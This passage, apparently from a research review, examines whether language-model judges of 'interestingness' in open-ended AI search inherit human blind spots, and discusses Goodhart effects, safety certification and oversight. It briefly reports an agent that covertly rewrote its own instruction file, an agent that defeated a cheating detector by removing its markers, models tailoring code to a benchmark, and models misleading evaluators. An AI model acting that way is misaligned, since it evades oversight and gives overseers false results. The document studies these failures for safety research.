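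The last step doesn't always follow. Suppose two subjects are equally valuable and offer equally many tasks, but people have written 90 papers on one and 10 on the other. If an automated search divides its next 900 papers in the same proportion, the neglected subject gets 90 of them and keeps its 10 per cent share, so the neglect doesn't grow. It does grow if the judge favours the popular subject more strongly than people did. OMNI's weights make a boring task a thousand times less likely to be chosen than an interesting one. If the judge called the neglected subject's tasks boring and the other's interesting, the neglected subject would get about one of the next 900 papers, and its share would fall to about 1 per cent.

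The loop might also never start. OMNI's judge mostly rates a task as boring because it resembles something the agent can already do, and an obscure subject resembles very little. A model prompted to look for novelty could even favour an obscure subject. The bias thesis holds only if the model treats how little people say about a subject as a sign that the subject isn't worthwhile. Gangloff found that a language model is best at recognising the results mathematicians already teach and celebrate, but this is only a hint that models do so.

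### Genes that few people study

Human neglect is easier to measure, and biology has some of the best data. Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018), in *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, combined 36 sources of information on human genes. The genes that scientists had reported on by 1991 made up 16 per cent of the total but accounted for 49 per cent of the literature in 2015. An average gene in that group therefore had about five times as much literature written about it as an average gene outside it.

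The most-studied genes deserve some of this attention. Signs of importance, such as a link to a human trait in surveys of the whole genome, are three to five times as common among them as among the least-studied genes, but the most-studied genes get 13 times as much attention.

Convenience and habit seem to explain much of the rest. Stoeger and colleagues trained a program to predict how many papers each gene had, using 430 physical, chemical and biological features. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the real numbers, where 1 would be a perfect match. Just 15 features accounted for nearly all of its accuracy, including the gene's length and the amount of its product in cells. Biologists had already suspected that each of these affects how easy a gene is to study with traditional methods. Adding the number of papers on related genes in laboratory organisms, such as mice and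 flies, raised the correlation to 0.87.

Funding followed the same pattern. The program's predictions of how much the US National Institutes of Health spent on each gene had a correlation of 0.70 with actual spending. Predictions based solely on known links between genes and diseases had a correlation of 0.43, and adding those links to the other features raised the correlation from 0.70 to only 0.73.

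The imbalance in how much biologists study different genes has stayed about the same since 2000. Stoeger and colleagues estimate that at recent rates biologists would need at least another five decades to study every gene sufficiently. Even grants meant for exploratory research reproduce the imbalance, and junior scientists who choose a little-studied gene may be risking their careers.

According to *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*, experiments that test thousands of genes at once often pick out little-studied ones, but these genes disappear when researchers summarise and write up their results. A language model trained on papers learns from what is left. A search with access to the raw results could still find the missing genes, but its judge would have learned from the papers which genes people talk about.

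### Discoveries that nobody is in a position to make

People also miss discoveries because no one person knows enough to make them. In the 1980s the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that one group of papers linked Raynaud's disorder, a circulation problem, to thick blood, while another showed that fish oil makes blood thinner. Fish oil might therefore help, but nobody in either field had put the two facts together. Later experiments supported the idea.

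Sourati and Evans (2023), in *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence*, turned this observation into a method. They built a network that connects materials, useful properties and the scientists who have written about them, and sent a simulated walker through it. The walker starts at a property, moves to a random paper that mentions it, then to one of the paper's authors or materials, then to another paper by that author or about that material, and so on. The more often it reaches a material, the more likely scientists interested in the property are to hear of that material.

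This method predicted discoveries well. Using only papers published before 2001, it chose 50 materials for each of three energy-related properties. On average, its predictions were about twice as precise as those of a program trained on the text of the papers. For COVID-19, 36 to 38 per cent of the treatments it picked entered clinical trials within a year, compared with 10 per cent of the text program's picks. Scientists' next discoveries evidently depend a good deal on whom they know and what they have worked on before.

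Sourati and Evans then ran the method in reverse to find ideas that scientists were unlikely to reach. They gave each candidate one score for plausibility, based on the literature, and another for its distance from the people who study the property. A setting called β controls how much each score counts. At −1 the program ranks candidates only by closeness to those people, at 0 only by plausibility, and at 1 only by distance from them.

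For most of the properties tested, the quality of the proposals did not fall until β reached about 0.4, even though scientists were by then much less likely to publish the same ideas. The best range for β was usually 0.2 to 0.3. Before quality fell, the average proposal scored higher than the average published discovery. If scientists already worked on the best ideas, moving away from them should have lowered the quality of the proposals.

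Those quality scores were calculated from existing theory and data, not measured in a laboratory, and were available for fewer than half of the properties. They would also miss any good idea that current theory gets wrong, so the method can look where few scientists are working but still depends on what scientists believe.

A language model may not inherit the kind of blind spot that Swanson found, where nobody had read both sets of papers, because a model can train on both. Neglected genes are a harder case, because the researchers had the evidence and left it out. A judge trained on their papers is more likely to learn that omission, since it looks like a considered opinion about what matters.

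### AI tools and the narrowing of science

Scientists' use of AI so far seems to have narrowed the range of subjects they study. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences and identified about 311,000 that used AI. They used an embedding model to measure how widely batches of papers were spread across subjects, and found that the spread was 4.63 per cent smaller for the AI papers than for the others. The difference appeared in all six sciences and in more than 70 per cent of their subfields.

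Individual scientists still have good reasons to use AI. Those who used it published three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received nearly five times as many citations. But papers that cited the same AI paper were 22 per cent less likely to engage with one another, which Hao and colleagues associate with more overlapping research.

Scientists used AI more in subjects with more available data. A subject's popularity, earlier impact and priority for funders were almost unrelated to how much they used it. This resembles the loop in the bias thesis, except that the search leaves out a subject because it has too little data, not because a judge finds it dull. Questions about how natural phenomena began are likely to be among those neglected, since data on origins are necessarily sparse.

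The evidence for the bias thesis is indirect. Most of the AI in these papers was older software for finding patterns in data, and people chose how to use it. Hao and colleagues also can't establish that AI caused the narrowing, because scientists in crowded, data-rich fields may have been the first to find it useful. A system such as OMNI-EPIC, which produces its own data in a simulator, would avoid the shortage of data, but only for phenomena the simulator can reproduce.

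### Do language models have fewer ideas than people?

A search could miss even more than people do if its language model has a narrower range of ideas than the people it learned from. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave language models 100 open-ended requests based on real users' messages and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They then scored how similar the answers were, with 1 meaning identical.

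Jiang and colleagues found that a single model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, most of the answers compared it to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver. Jiang and colleagues warn that combining several models may add little variety. If models are also this similar when they invent tasks, a search can't get past one model's blind spots just by adding another model.

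Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that much of this similarity comes from answering the same question. Jiang and colleagues' one point of comparison was pairs of answers to different requests, which scored between 0.1 and 0.2. But any two metaphors about time share a subject, a format and some vocabulary, so Schaeffer and colleagues looked at answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief.

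Between 20 and 32 per cent of these pairs scored above 0.8, depending on whether a language model or a clustering program had sorted the ideas. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, which used a setting meant to make answers more varied, 61.2 per cent of all pairs of answers to the same request scored above 0.8. That is two to three times the rate expected if the answers in each pair held different ideas. The effect is smaller under the stricter comparison, but it is still there.

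Neither team knows how varied people's answers would be. The river is an ancient human metaphor for time, so a model that keeps using it might be copying people. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three of the requests but dropped the results because they suspected that language models had written most of them. The current text of *Artificial Hivemind* also says that its comparison with unrelated answers gives only a sense of scale and is not a matched baseline.

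The two teams also emphasise different remedies. Jiang and colleagues want developers to train models for variety, so that users don't have to ask for it. Schaeffer and colleagues show that changing the request already helps. For example, they told 15 models to write as a poet known for startling images, or to work out what most models would say and then do something else. The answers became more spread out, and the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48 per cent to about 35. But the number of different ideas didn't reliably increase. Rewording apparently led models to use their rarer ideas more often without giving them many new ones.

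These experiments probably exaggerate the problem for an open-ended search, because they repeatedly ask a model the same question. OMNI-EPIC shows its model a different set of earlier tasks each time and asks for something new. A more informative test would run the search many times with different language models and count the tasks that turn up with only one model.

### Whose interests do the data contain?

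So far "people" has meant everyone whose writing a model learned from, but some groups contributed far more of it than others. Jiang and colleagues worry that as models settle on dominant expressions, including "Western-centric" metaphors such as the river of time, they could crowd out other ways of seeing the world. This concern is plausible, but their data can't test it because they used only requests in English. They list this as a limitation, although they expect to find similar repetition in other languages.

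The river is not a very good example either. The Greek philosopher Heraclitus used a river as an image of constant change, but Confucius is also said to have stood by one and remarked that everything passes like this, day and night. Models can give the same answer often because it is Western, because it is common in many cultures, or because training has made them repetitive. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need answers from people in many places, and the Hivemind dispute lacks that same human baseline.

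Jiang and colleagues have more direct evidence about judging. They had 25 people rate each of 750 answers and compared the average ratings with scores from language models and from reward models, which developers use to train other models towards preferred answers. The scores matched people's ratings less well for answers that the raters disagreed about. If the same is true of judgements of interest, a model judge would be least reliable on tasks that excite some people and bore others, which is where it matters most whose taste the model learned.

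The method may cause part of this decline, because a group's average rating is less steady when its members disagree. Comparing one half of the human raters with the other, as Mishra and colleagues did for mathematics problems, would show how much of the decline is due to the models.

Even a model that represented everyone fairly could miss what matters to a minority. If it averages over the whole internet, it may rate a farming technique as minor even when the technique matters a great deal to a million people in one region. An operator could prompt the model to consider a particular group's interests, but would first have to know that the group had been left out.

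### Can a growing archive help?

Faldor and colleagues suggest that as OMNI-EPIC's archive of discoveries grows, both the judge and the model that invents tasks could generalise well beyond human data, but they leave the question to future research.

Experiments by Faldor and colleagues are somewhat encouraging. None of the three starting tasks contained moving objects, yet the system invented moving platforms, and buttons and levers for the robot to operate. The researchers also searched online for the worlds it had produced and didn't find the same ones. But people have long built and written about moving platforms, so inventing them took the system beyond its starting tasks without taking it beyond human experience.

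The archive also lacks evidence of the judge's blind spots, because the robot never trains on tasks the judge rejects. The system can't learn that a rejected task would have been useful, and it learns from failures only on tasks the judge let the robot attempt. Another thousand rounds would therefore give it almost no chance to learn what the judge has missed, although it could learn more about what the robot can do.

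Even after the search leaves human data behind, it may still miss what people overlooked, because the judge may fall back on its own biases. Researchers could test this by building a world in which a dull-sounding skill, such as sorting gravel by size, makes many later tasks possible. They could then compare how soon the search learns the skill with and without the judge.

### Judging by results

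In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton propose a more radical solution, which is for AI to learn mainly from the consequences of its own actions. They argue that if people rate actions by how good they look beforehand, which they call human prejudgement, an agent can't discover better strategies that those people fail to appreciate. People can still provide feedback, but it should be about results, such as how a cake tasted rather than how good its recipe looks.

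By this standard, a model of interestingness prejudges tasks based on what people have written about other tasks. Results can't easily replace it, though, because they show whether an attempt worked but not what to work on next. Researchers added a judge to open-ended search because there was no final result to measure. Silver and Sutton also acknowledge a safety drawback, since systems that move away from human data and human ways of thinking may be harder to interpret.

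Mathematics is a good place to see what happens when we judge work by its results, because a proof is correct or incorrect whatever anyone thinks of its style. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. As Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) explains, the conjecture states roughly that when a problem requires satisfying many constraints at once, even a poor approximate solution can be extremely hard to find.

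Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for many years, described the AI's approach in messages that Aaronson published. The proof relies on a code, a redundant way of writing information that lets a quick test of a few places expose errors. The AI built a "completely new bizarre code" by a complicated recursive construction, rather than using any of the experts' standard codes for this kind of argument. Moshkovitz suspects that a proof using a more natural code may also exist. An adviser with conventional taste might well have told the AI to look for that proof.

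AI has also found answers that experts had thought unlikely or impossible. Aaronson lists a quantum computing result that is the opposite of what most researchers in the area had expected. Quanta Magazine reports that AI found a mathematical object whose existence an influential 1996 paper had ruled out. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture. The mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood told Scientific American (*OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*) that people's belief in the conjecture had probably limited their progress.

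The unit distance result also fits the idea that models are good at connecting fields that people keep apart. The proof used existing mathematical tools, but Quanta Magazine (2026) describes it as innovative because it brought in ideas from a distant area.

All these models had presumably learned from the same literature as the experts, including its mistaken beliefs. Training on human writing evidently doesn't confine a model to what people expect, at least when it can check its work. This is strong evidence against the most pessimistic form of the bias thesis, that a system trained on human data can only rearrange human ideas.

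But people had chosen the questions. Erdős posed the unit distance problem, the computer scientist Subhash Khot posed the Unique Games Conjecture, and Aaronson and a colleague posed the quantum problem in 2007. The proofs show that AI can get past human blind spots about methods and answers. They are much weaker evidence that it can get past blind spots about which questions to ask, and choosing questions is what a model of interestingness is for. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, OpenAI's Noam Brown said in August 2026 that the company's Astra model was not yet "posing interesting new conjectures". Such conjectures would be better evidence, although someone would still have to decide which were interesting.

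### When a blind spot is dangerous

A dull hazard can still hurt people. Suppose a hospital uses an open-ended search to look for ways its drug pumps could fail. A model trained on human writing, judging which failures are interesting, might favour an elaborate cyberattack over a menu where two dosage units look alike, although the menu could easily harm more patients. The search would return a long list of interesting dangers, and the hospital might conclude from its length that the pumps had been thoroughly checked.

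Research on the coronavirus suggests that even an emergency may not overcome this kind of neglect. *COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns* looked at human genes that large experiments had linked to the disease. Early in the pandemic, researchers largely ignored those genes unless they had been studied more than others before the pandemic, even though the work was urgent and well funded and scientists had a list of genes to investigate. The study couldn't determine how important each gene was, and later research may have caught up.

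Anchoring a search to human taste makes it easier for people to follow, but could also make such omissions harder for them to catch. Suppose a judge overlooks 10 per cent of hazards, and so do the people who review its work. If the two sets of omissions are unrelated, only 1 per cent of hazards get past both, but if the judge and the reviewers have exactly the same taste, the full 10 per cent do. A formula for novelty would produce more nonsense for the reviewers to throw away, but its omissions would be less likely to match theirs.

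Blind spots can protect people when a search creates new things, because the search won't create whatever is dangerous in the regions it avoids. A chemistry program that skips a family of poisons because they are rated uninteresting won't invent any of them. The omission is dangerous mainly when the hazard already exists, like the confusing menu, or when someone else is likely to find it first.

Looking where people don't therefore matters more in a search for hazards than in a search for new products. The operators of a hazard search could borrow the idea behind Sourati and Evans's β and give extra weight to subjects with few papers and few experts. They would also need to estimate how much harm each hazard could do, so that obscure but trivial faults don't fill up the search. Those estimates will be least reliable for the least-studied subjects, so the operators would have to spend some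 of their effort gathering basic data before anyone could say whether a danger existed.

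## What happens when a search pushes hard against the borrowed judgement, and can it be corrected?

Tests of agreement between models and people mostly measure how well a judge does on average, but a search produces many candidates and pursues the ones the judge scores highest. A candidate can score high because it is interesting or because the judge made a mistake in its favour, and the harder a search selects, the larger the mistakes it picks up.

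Zhang and colleagues predict that any model of interestingness, including their own, will show pathologies once a system optimises against it. They cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For example, if a task generator is trained to produce tasks that the model rates as interesting, then after enough training a high rating might no longer be a good sign that a task is interesting.

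Neither OMNI nor OMNI-EPIC pushes nearly that hard against its judge. OMNI's judge mostly sorts a fixed list of tasks, and OMNI-EPIC's accepts or rejects one new task at a time. Neither system uses the judge's verdicts to train the model that writes the tasks, so their good results don't show how reliable the judge would be if a search pushed harder.

### Choosing the winner also chooses the error

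Suppose the true interest of tasks follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The judge's score is the true interest plus an error that has the same distribution but is independent of the true interest. Since the errors average zero, the scores are neither too high nor too low on average.

A search now generates 100 tasks and picks the one with the highest score. The scores have a variance of 1 + 1 = 2, so their standard deviation is 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, which gives the winner a score of about 3.55. Interest and error contribute equally to the spread of scores, so on average half of the winner's score, about 1.77, is real interest and the other half is error.

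| Candidates | Winner's score | Winner's true interest | True interest of the best task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

In this example, the judge overrates the winner more and more as the search grows, but the winner still keeps getting better. If people audited a random sample of tasks, they would find that the judge's errors average zero and might conclude that its scores needed no correction. They would have to check the winners to discover that the judge overrates the tasks the search pursues.

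### When more searching gives worse results

Normal distributions have thin tails, so very large errors almost never occur. Suppose instead that one task in a thousand fools the judge and gets 10 extra points, whatever its true interest. A search of 100 candidates has a 10 per cent chance of including at least one such task, which would almost always win. Averaged over many such searches, the winner's true interest is 1.6. With 1,000 candidates, the chance rises to 63 per cent and the winner's average true interest falls to 1.0. But its average score nearly doubles, from 4.2 to 8.3, so someone who saw only the scores would think the larger search had done much better.

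*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general result of this kind for a search that selects for ever higher scores, assuming that the error in the score is independent of the true value. If extreme errors are sufficiently more common than extreme true values, the selected items end up no better than average. But their true value keeps rising if extreme errors are rare enough, as they are in a normal distribution, and true value has no upper limit.

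Over-optimisation can also do harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further is useless, from a strong form, in which it damages the real goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) works through a case where the largest errors tend to occur when the true value is low. In that case, maximising the measure drives the true value to zero, its lowest possible level. A judge of interestingness would have this problem if it gave its highest scores to grand-sounding tasks with no substance.

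Kwa and colleagues also examined two reward models for training chatbots and found scores that looked thin-tailed, which is mildly reassuring. But they think errors in practice are probably not independent of true value, and neither model scored how interesting something was.

### Searches that gamed their scores

This problem has already appeared in some searches. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023) used a language model to score creative texts in a search for good and varied ones, then asked people to rate the results. The people's ratings generally rose with the model's scores, so the model was a useful guide. But some search methods produced more texts whose high scores from the model overstated their quality.

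Gaming can arise in a search without anyone asking for it. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) had three leading language models repeatedly rewrite small programs to run faster, keeping a new version only if it did better in the conditions being measured. Of 53 improvements, 16 did not carry over to conditions that Gallego had held back. Two of these were harmless, because the hardware left no room for a gain, but most of the others had been tailored to the test. A judgement of what is interesting is vaguer than the measured speed used as the score here, and is probably easier to satisfy by accident.

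*Evolution without an Oracle* (2025) is more optimistic. It reports that a search can be stable with a language model as its only judge, provided the system first breaks a vague goal into specific requirements. This may work well for writing a report or designing a web page, but it's harder to apply to interest. Zhang and colleagues turned to a language model precisely because people can't spell out what makes a task interesting.

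### Approval that expires

A judge that is right about today's tasks may be wrong about next year's. Sheth and colleagues make this central to their argument that safety work must come before the deployment of open-ended agents. Write R(t, u) for the expected harm of the artifact that the system produces at time u, estimated from what an observer knows at time t. Let ε be the highest acceptable risk. Safety certification fails if there are times t < u < v such that

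R(t, u) ≤ ε and R(t, v) > ε.

One future artifact can look acceptably safe while a later one from the same system does not, so passing the first doesn't justify passing the system. Sheth and colleagues give a matching condition for alignment, which replaces harm with a measure of how badly an artifact fits human values.

The formula leaves out the most worrying case, in which an observer wrongly expects a dangerous artifact to be safe. Both risks in the formula are estimates made at time t, so it describes an observer who can already tell that the later artifact is too dangerous. The mistaken observer would have R(t, v) ≤ ε and see no failure until the artifact arrived. Novelty makes such mistakes more likely, but it doesn't make the artifacts harmful, since a program could invent new board games for ever without hurting anyone.

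In one reported incident, an agent running on software called OpenClaw set up a nightly job that added new instructions to the file governing its own behaviour. Its users noticed two weeks later. Any approval based on checks they had made before the job first ran was for an agent with different instructions.

Sheth and colleagues raise two further worries about judges of interest. The judge may be misaligned with human values, so that the search fills up with new but uninformative, misleading or repetitive artifacts. People's values may also shift towards whatever machines produce, so that people adapt to a system that was supposed to adapt to them. In support of this second worry, they cite research in which language models learned to mislead the people evaluating them, but they don't measure any change in people's values. Such a change would be hard to notice, because the judge's ratings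 could match the public's perfectly while both drifted away from what people would have endorsed ten years earlier.

Sheth and colleagues also answer three opposing views. Some researchers argue that groups of agents may learn to cooperate and regulate themselves. Sheth and colleagues reply that cooperation in controlled experiments may not last in long, loosely constrained runs, and that groups can make failures worse as well as better. Others see open-ended search as a safety tool, since it can find weaknesses in a model before an attacker does. Sheth and colleagues accept this but say that the same inventiveness can also produce failures that are harder to predict. The third view is that constraints on open-ended systems may not work, or may destroy what makes the systems useful. Sheth and colleagues reply that they want early analysis of the risks, not broad restrictions. That answers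 the objection about usefulness, but not the objection that constraints may not work, because early analysis wouldn't make ineffective constraints effective.

### Asking people again

As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose open-endedness with human feedback, which means continually retraining the judge on people's assessments of its choices. This could correct bad judgements, teach the judge about unfamiliar skills or adapt it to a particular field.

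They left the method for future work. *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback* (2023) describes a closely related method, which learns from people's feedback which differences between results matter, then searches for results that differ in those ways. It produced more varied pictures from an image generator. But learning what people see as different is only part of learning what they find worthwhile.

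Training chatbots on human preferences poses a similar problem. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested how much repeated feedback helps. They trained a small judge model on preferences, trained a language model to score well with it, and collected preferences on the new answers. They did this for four rounds, using a reward model with 7 billion parameters to supply the preferences instead of people. After one round, optimising too hard for the judge model's score made the answers much worse, as measured by the reward model. After four rounds the damage was far smaller, especially when each new judge model was trained on all the preferences collected so far. The gains levelled off after about three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained.

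The experiment also showed that a better judge doesn't necessarily rescue a model that has already learned to exploit a bad one. The most reliable approach was to restart from the original language model in every round. Models that carried on from the previous round often failed to recover. An open-ended search can't easily restart like this, because it builds on its archive of earlier discoveries. Its operators might have to choose between keeping discoveries that a faulty judge selected and throwing away years of work.

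*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) offers a compromise. In one experiment, the system improves programs that write scientific papers along with programs that review them. A new reviewer replaces the old one only if it scores better on a test that includes a fixed set of papers with known accept or reject decisions. After the first replacement, candidate reviewers also earn credit for rejecting machine-written papers that an earlier reviewer had accepted. With each replacement, the system deletes the scores that depended on the old reviewer but keeps the papers and programs. The experiment produced a reviewer that was equally strict with human and machine work.

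A search for interesting tasks could do the same, with a fixed set of human verdicts as the anchor. This would help people notice if their own taste was drifting, but it would also hold back changes they would welcome. Rewarding a new judge for rejecting everything its predecessor liked would be too crude, since some of those tasks were presumably good. The fixed set would also have to include verdicts on tasks from the search itself, because Mishra and colleagues found that a model's agreement with people on human-written problems didn't predict its agreement on machine-written ones.

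The main difficulty is the amount of human attention required. If a search produces 10,000 tasks a day and each takes a minute to rate, rating them all would take about 167 hours, a day's work for about 21 people on eight-hour shifts. Ecoffet and colleagues warned in 2020 that interactive search can require too much human time to be practical, and called for research into which kinds of human input achieve the most. The examples above suggest spending most of the ratings on the highest-scoring tasks, because selection concentrates the judge's errors there. Some ratings should still go to rejected tasks, because otherwise nobody would find the judge's blind spots.

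Rewriting the judge's instructions takes less work than retraining it, and it worked when OMNI's judge misunderstood synonyms, but it doesn't always work. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes six rounds of improving a judge's instructions for a self-improving agent. Changing the guidance on quality brought no progress in rounds two to five. The only gain came from fixing the order in which the judge had to give its output.

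### More judges, or a different kind of evidence

Averaging several judges helps if they make different mistakes. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the standard formula for how much. If J judges have errors with the same variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the error of their mean has the variance

σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

Four judges cut the variance to a quarter if their errors are unrelated, but don't cut it at all if their errors are identical. When Afrin and Shihab measured real reward models, a panel of four was equivalent to only about 1.5 independent judges. This figure may be slightly too low, because the study used another model as the standard of quality, and any mistakes in that standard look like mistakes that all the judges share.

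In the example with 100 candidates, one judge finds a winner with a true interest of 1.77. Four independent judges would raise this to 2.24, but a panel equivalent to 1.5 independent judges raises it only to 1.94. Afrin and Shihab saw a similarly modest benefit when they chose the best of 32 answers to school mathematics problems. A panel of five chose correctly about 3 percentage points more often than single judges did, though it did more to reduce inflated scores.

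The judges' agreement can't show whether they are right. Afrin and Shihab prove that the scores alone can't reveal an error that all the judges share, because the scores would look the same if that error were a real difference in quality. Detecting it requires outside evidence, such as a human rating or a test that a program can run.

A panel can also fail completely when its members share the same errors. Eisenstein, Nagpal, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that panels reduced gaming and worked better when their members had been trained separately from the start, but some faults survived because every member had them. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model trained to score well with a panel at first became better at mathematics problems. With longer training, its scores kept rising while its answers became less accurate.

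Combining a judge with something a program can measure may be better. Gangloff's mixture of a language model and simple features of theorems beat either alone. In the 100-candidate example, adding one measurement that is as accurate as the judge but has unrelated errors raises the winner's true interest to 2.05. Adding three more models to make a realistic panel of four raises it less.

Few fields have such measurements. Mathematicians can compare the length of a proof with the length of the theorem, but a kitchen task has no obvious equivalent. A search can also exploit the measured features, for example by padding its proofs. The formulas for curiosity failed in this way, so the mixture works best when it is hard for a search to exploit both parts at once.

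### Leaving some of the search unjudged

None of these methods helps much when every judge rates a good task as dull. Operators could address this by reserving part of the search for tasks chosen without the judge. OMNI does this to a very small extent, because it still occasionally practises tasks judged boring.

The Crafter test has 15 interesting and 90 boring tasks. If learning progress is equal on all of them, a boring task comes up about once in 15,000 practice sessions. If the program chose a tenth of the sessions by learning progress alone, each boring task would come up about once in 1,000. The interesting tasks would still get 91 per cent of the training, down from 99.4. The operators would also learn whether practising a supposedly boring task made later tasks easier, which the judge's ratings don't show.

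Much of the time reserved for unjudged tasks would go to ones as trivial as rearranging silverware. In a search that invents its own tasks, someone or something also has to propose the unjudged ones. If the language model that judges tasks also proposes these, they may reflect its blind spots.

Loosening the judge also leaves more tasks to check for harm. Suppose a search proposes 10,000 tasks a day, the judge lets 1,000 through, and one task in a hundred is harmful, regardless of how interesting it is. The harm check then receives 10 harmful tasks, and if it misses a tenth of them, one gets past. If the operators loosen the judge to let 5,000 tasks through, five get past. To bring that back to one, the check could miss only 2 per cent of harmful tasks, even though the tasks would be less familiar and mistakes probably more common.

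Sheth and colleagues describe a broader conflict between speed, novelty and safety, in which improving any two must worsen the third. This seems too strong as a law, since a better harm check could improve safety without making the search slower or less inventive. But the conflict is real if the check stays the same, and operators can then reduce human bias if they accept either more risk or a slower search.

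### Limits and rules

Sheth and colleagues suggest limiting how complex a search's artifacts can be, or how much each can differ from the last, so that people can keep up with what the system makes. These limits slow the search down, which addresses the problem of incomprehensible artifacts and may give people time to notice drift. They would also block any discovery that needs a large jump.

Small steps can still add up. If each program may be at most 10 per cent longer than the one before, the fiftieth generation can be 117 times as long as the original. The operators would also need an overall limit on length, or a pause for people to catch up. Neither would make an artifact harmless, because a dangerous instruction can be very short.

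The separate check on harm could rely on fixed rules. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* recommends letting such rules overrule the language model, so that a task that breaks one is rejected however highly the model rates it. A rule such as "the robot may not leave the test area" applies however exciting a proposal is. But somebody has to think of the rule first, and rules cover familiar dangers better than strange ones. A language model can look for dangers that nobody listed, but like the original judge, it can be fooled.

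The paper goes too far when it assumes a system can't learn to get around fixed checks. The Darwin Gödel Machine's detector for faked tool use was a fixed check, and one version of the agent defeated it by removing the markers the detector relied on. A check is safer if the system can't edit the check or the records it uses.

Repeated attempts weaken any check that makes mistakes. If a harm check wrongly passes one harmful task in a hundred, and a search can submit 100 independent rewrites of a rejected task, the chance that at least one gets through is 63 per cent. Operators can limit the number of attempts and withhold the exact reason for a rejection, but both measures make it harder to fix harmless tasks that the check rejected by mistake.

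### An experiment that could settle part of the dispute

Ecoffet and colleagues proposed a benchmark for selective discovery that could test the safety thesis directly. It uses MAP-Elites, a search method that *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes as filling in a grid. Each square, or niche, stands for a kind of solution, and the program keeps the best solution it has found for each. It repeatedly picks a stored solution, changes it slightly and saves the result if it beats the one already in its square. In the benchmark, the search must find good solutions for a list of desirable niches without ever finding good ones for forbidden niches.

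Researchers could test a judge of interest in a simulated house where a robot learns household tasks. Useful niches might include washing dishes and putting away shopping, while starting a fire and flooding the bathroom might be forbidden. One group of runs would choose tasks by learning progress alone, a second would add a judge of interest, and a third would add both the judge and a harm check. Comparing the third group with a fourth, which has the harm check but no judge, would show whether the judge contributes anything to safety once there is a check. All the groups should get the same amount of computing.

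The researchers would count how many forbidden niches each search entered, how many useful niches it filled, and how many of its results people could explain. They could test whether people can explain a robot's behaviour by asking them to predict what it would do if someone moved the furniture, since people who only felt that they understood it would do badly.

In the original proposal, the search algorithm receives both lists. Here the judge of interest should receive neither, because a judge given the forbidden list is already a harm check. The harm check should receive only half of the forbidden list, so that the other half can be used to test how it handles dangers that were not in its half. The forbidden niches should include some that people find fascinating, such as fires, and some they find dull, such as a slow leak. A single total could hide both effects if the judge draws the search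 towards fascinating dangers and away from dull ones.

Researchers should also vary how hard the search pushes, by having it choose the best of 1, 10 or 100 proposed tasks. If Goodhart's law applies, the gap between the judge's scores and human ratings of the chosen tasks will widen as the number of proposed tasks grows.

The safety thesis would have strong support if adding the judge made the search enter fewer forbidden niches while filling the same number of useful ones. If forbidden niches became rarer only when the researchers added the harm check, the safety gain would come from the check, and the judge would be a way to speed up learning. With the judge, the search could also fill three times as many useful niches but enter a few more forbidden ones, which would be an improvement only if the forbidden ones were not too bad.

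The benchmark dates from 2020, but nobody appears to have published this comparison. Ecoffet and colleagues also proposed a simpler version, in which a robot has to discover as many new ways of moving as possible without ever testing one that crashes into a wall. Even this version could need many runs to give firm answers about rare events. If 20 runs produced no crash, the chance of a crash in any one run could still be as high as 14 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Showing that the chance was below 1 per cent would take about 300 runs without a crash.

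## Does curiosity stop being a universal value once it is tied to humans?

Some people think any intelligent being would value curiosity, whatever its body or history. If they are right, an AI that learns from human writing what to be curious about gives up some of that universality by adopting the tastes of one species.

How much universality curiosity loses when it is tied to humans depends on whether it was universal in the first place. The best candidate for a universal kind of curiosity is compression progress, Schmidhuber's measure of how much an observer's description of its data shrinks as the observer learns.

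### Interest as saved bits

The main statement of the theory is by Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*. It starts from the idea that understanding data means finding a shorter way to describe them. Newton's law of gravity, written as a short piece of code, lets a physicist describe thousands of falling apples in far fewer bits than a list of all their positions would take. Data interest an observer for as long as the observer is still learning to shorten them:

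I(D, O(t)) ~ ∂B(D, O(t))/∂t.

D is the data and O(t) is the observer's state at time t. B is how beautiful the data are to that observer, which increases as the observer needs fewer bits to describe them. Interest, I, is how fast B increases. A tune someone knows by heart can still be beautiful but no longer interests them in this sense.

For a machine that learns in steps, the reward for curiosity is the number of bits saved:

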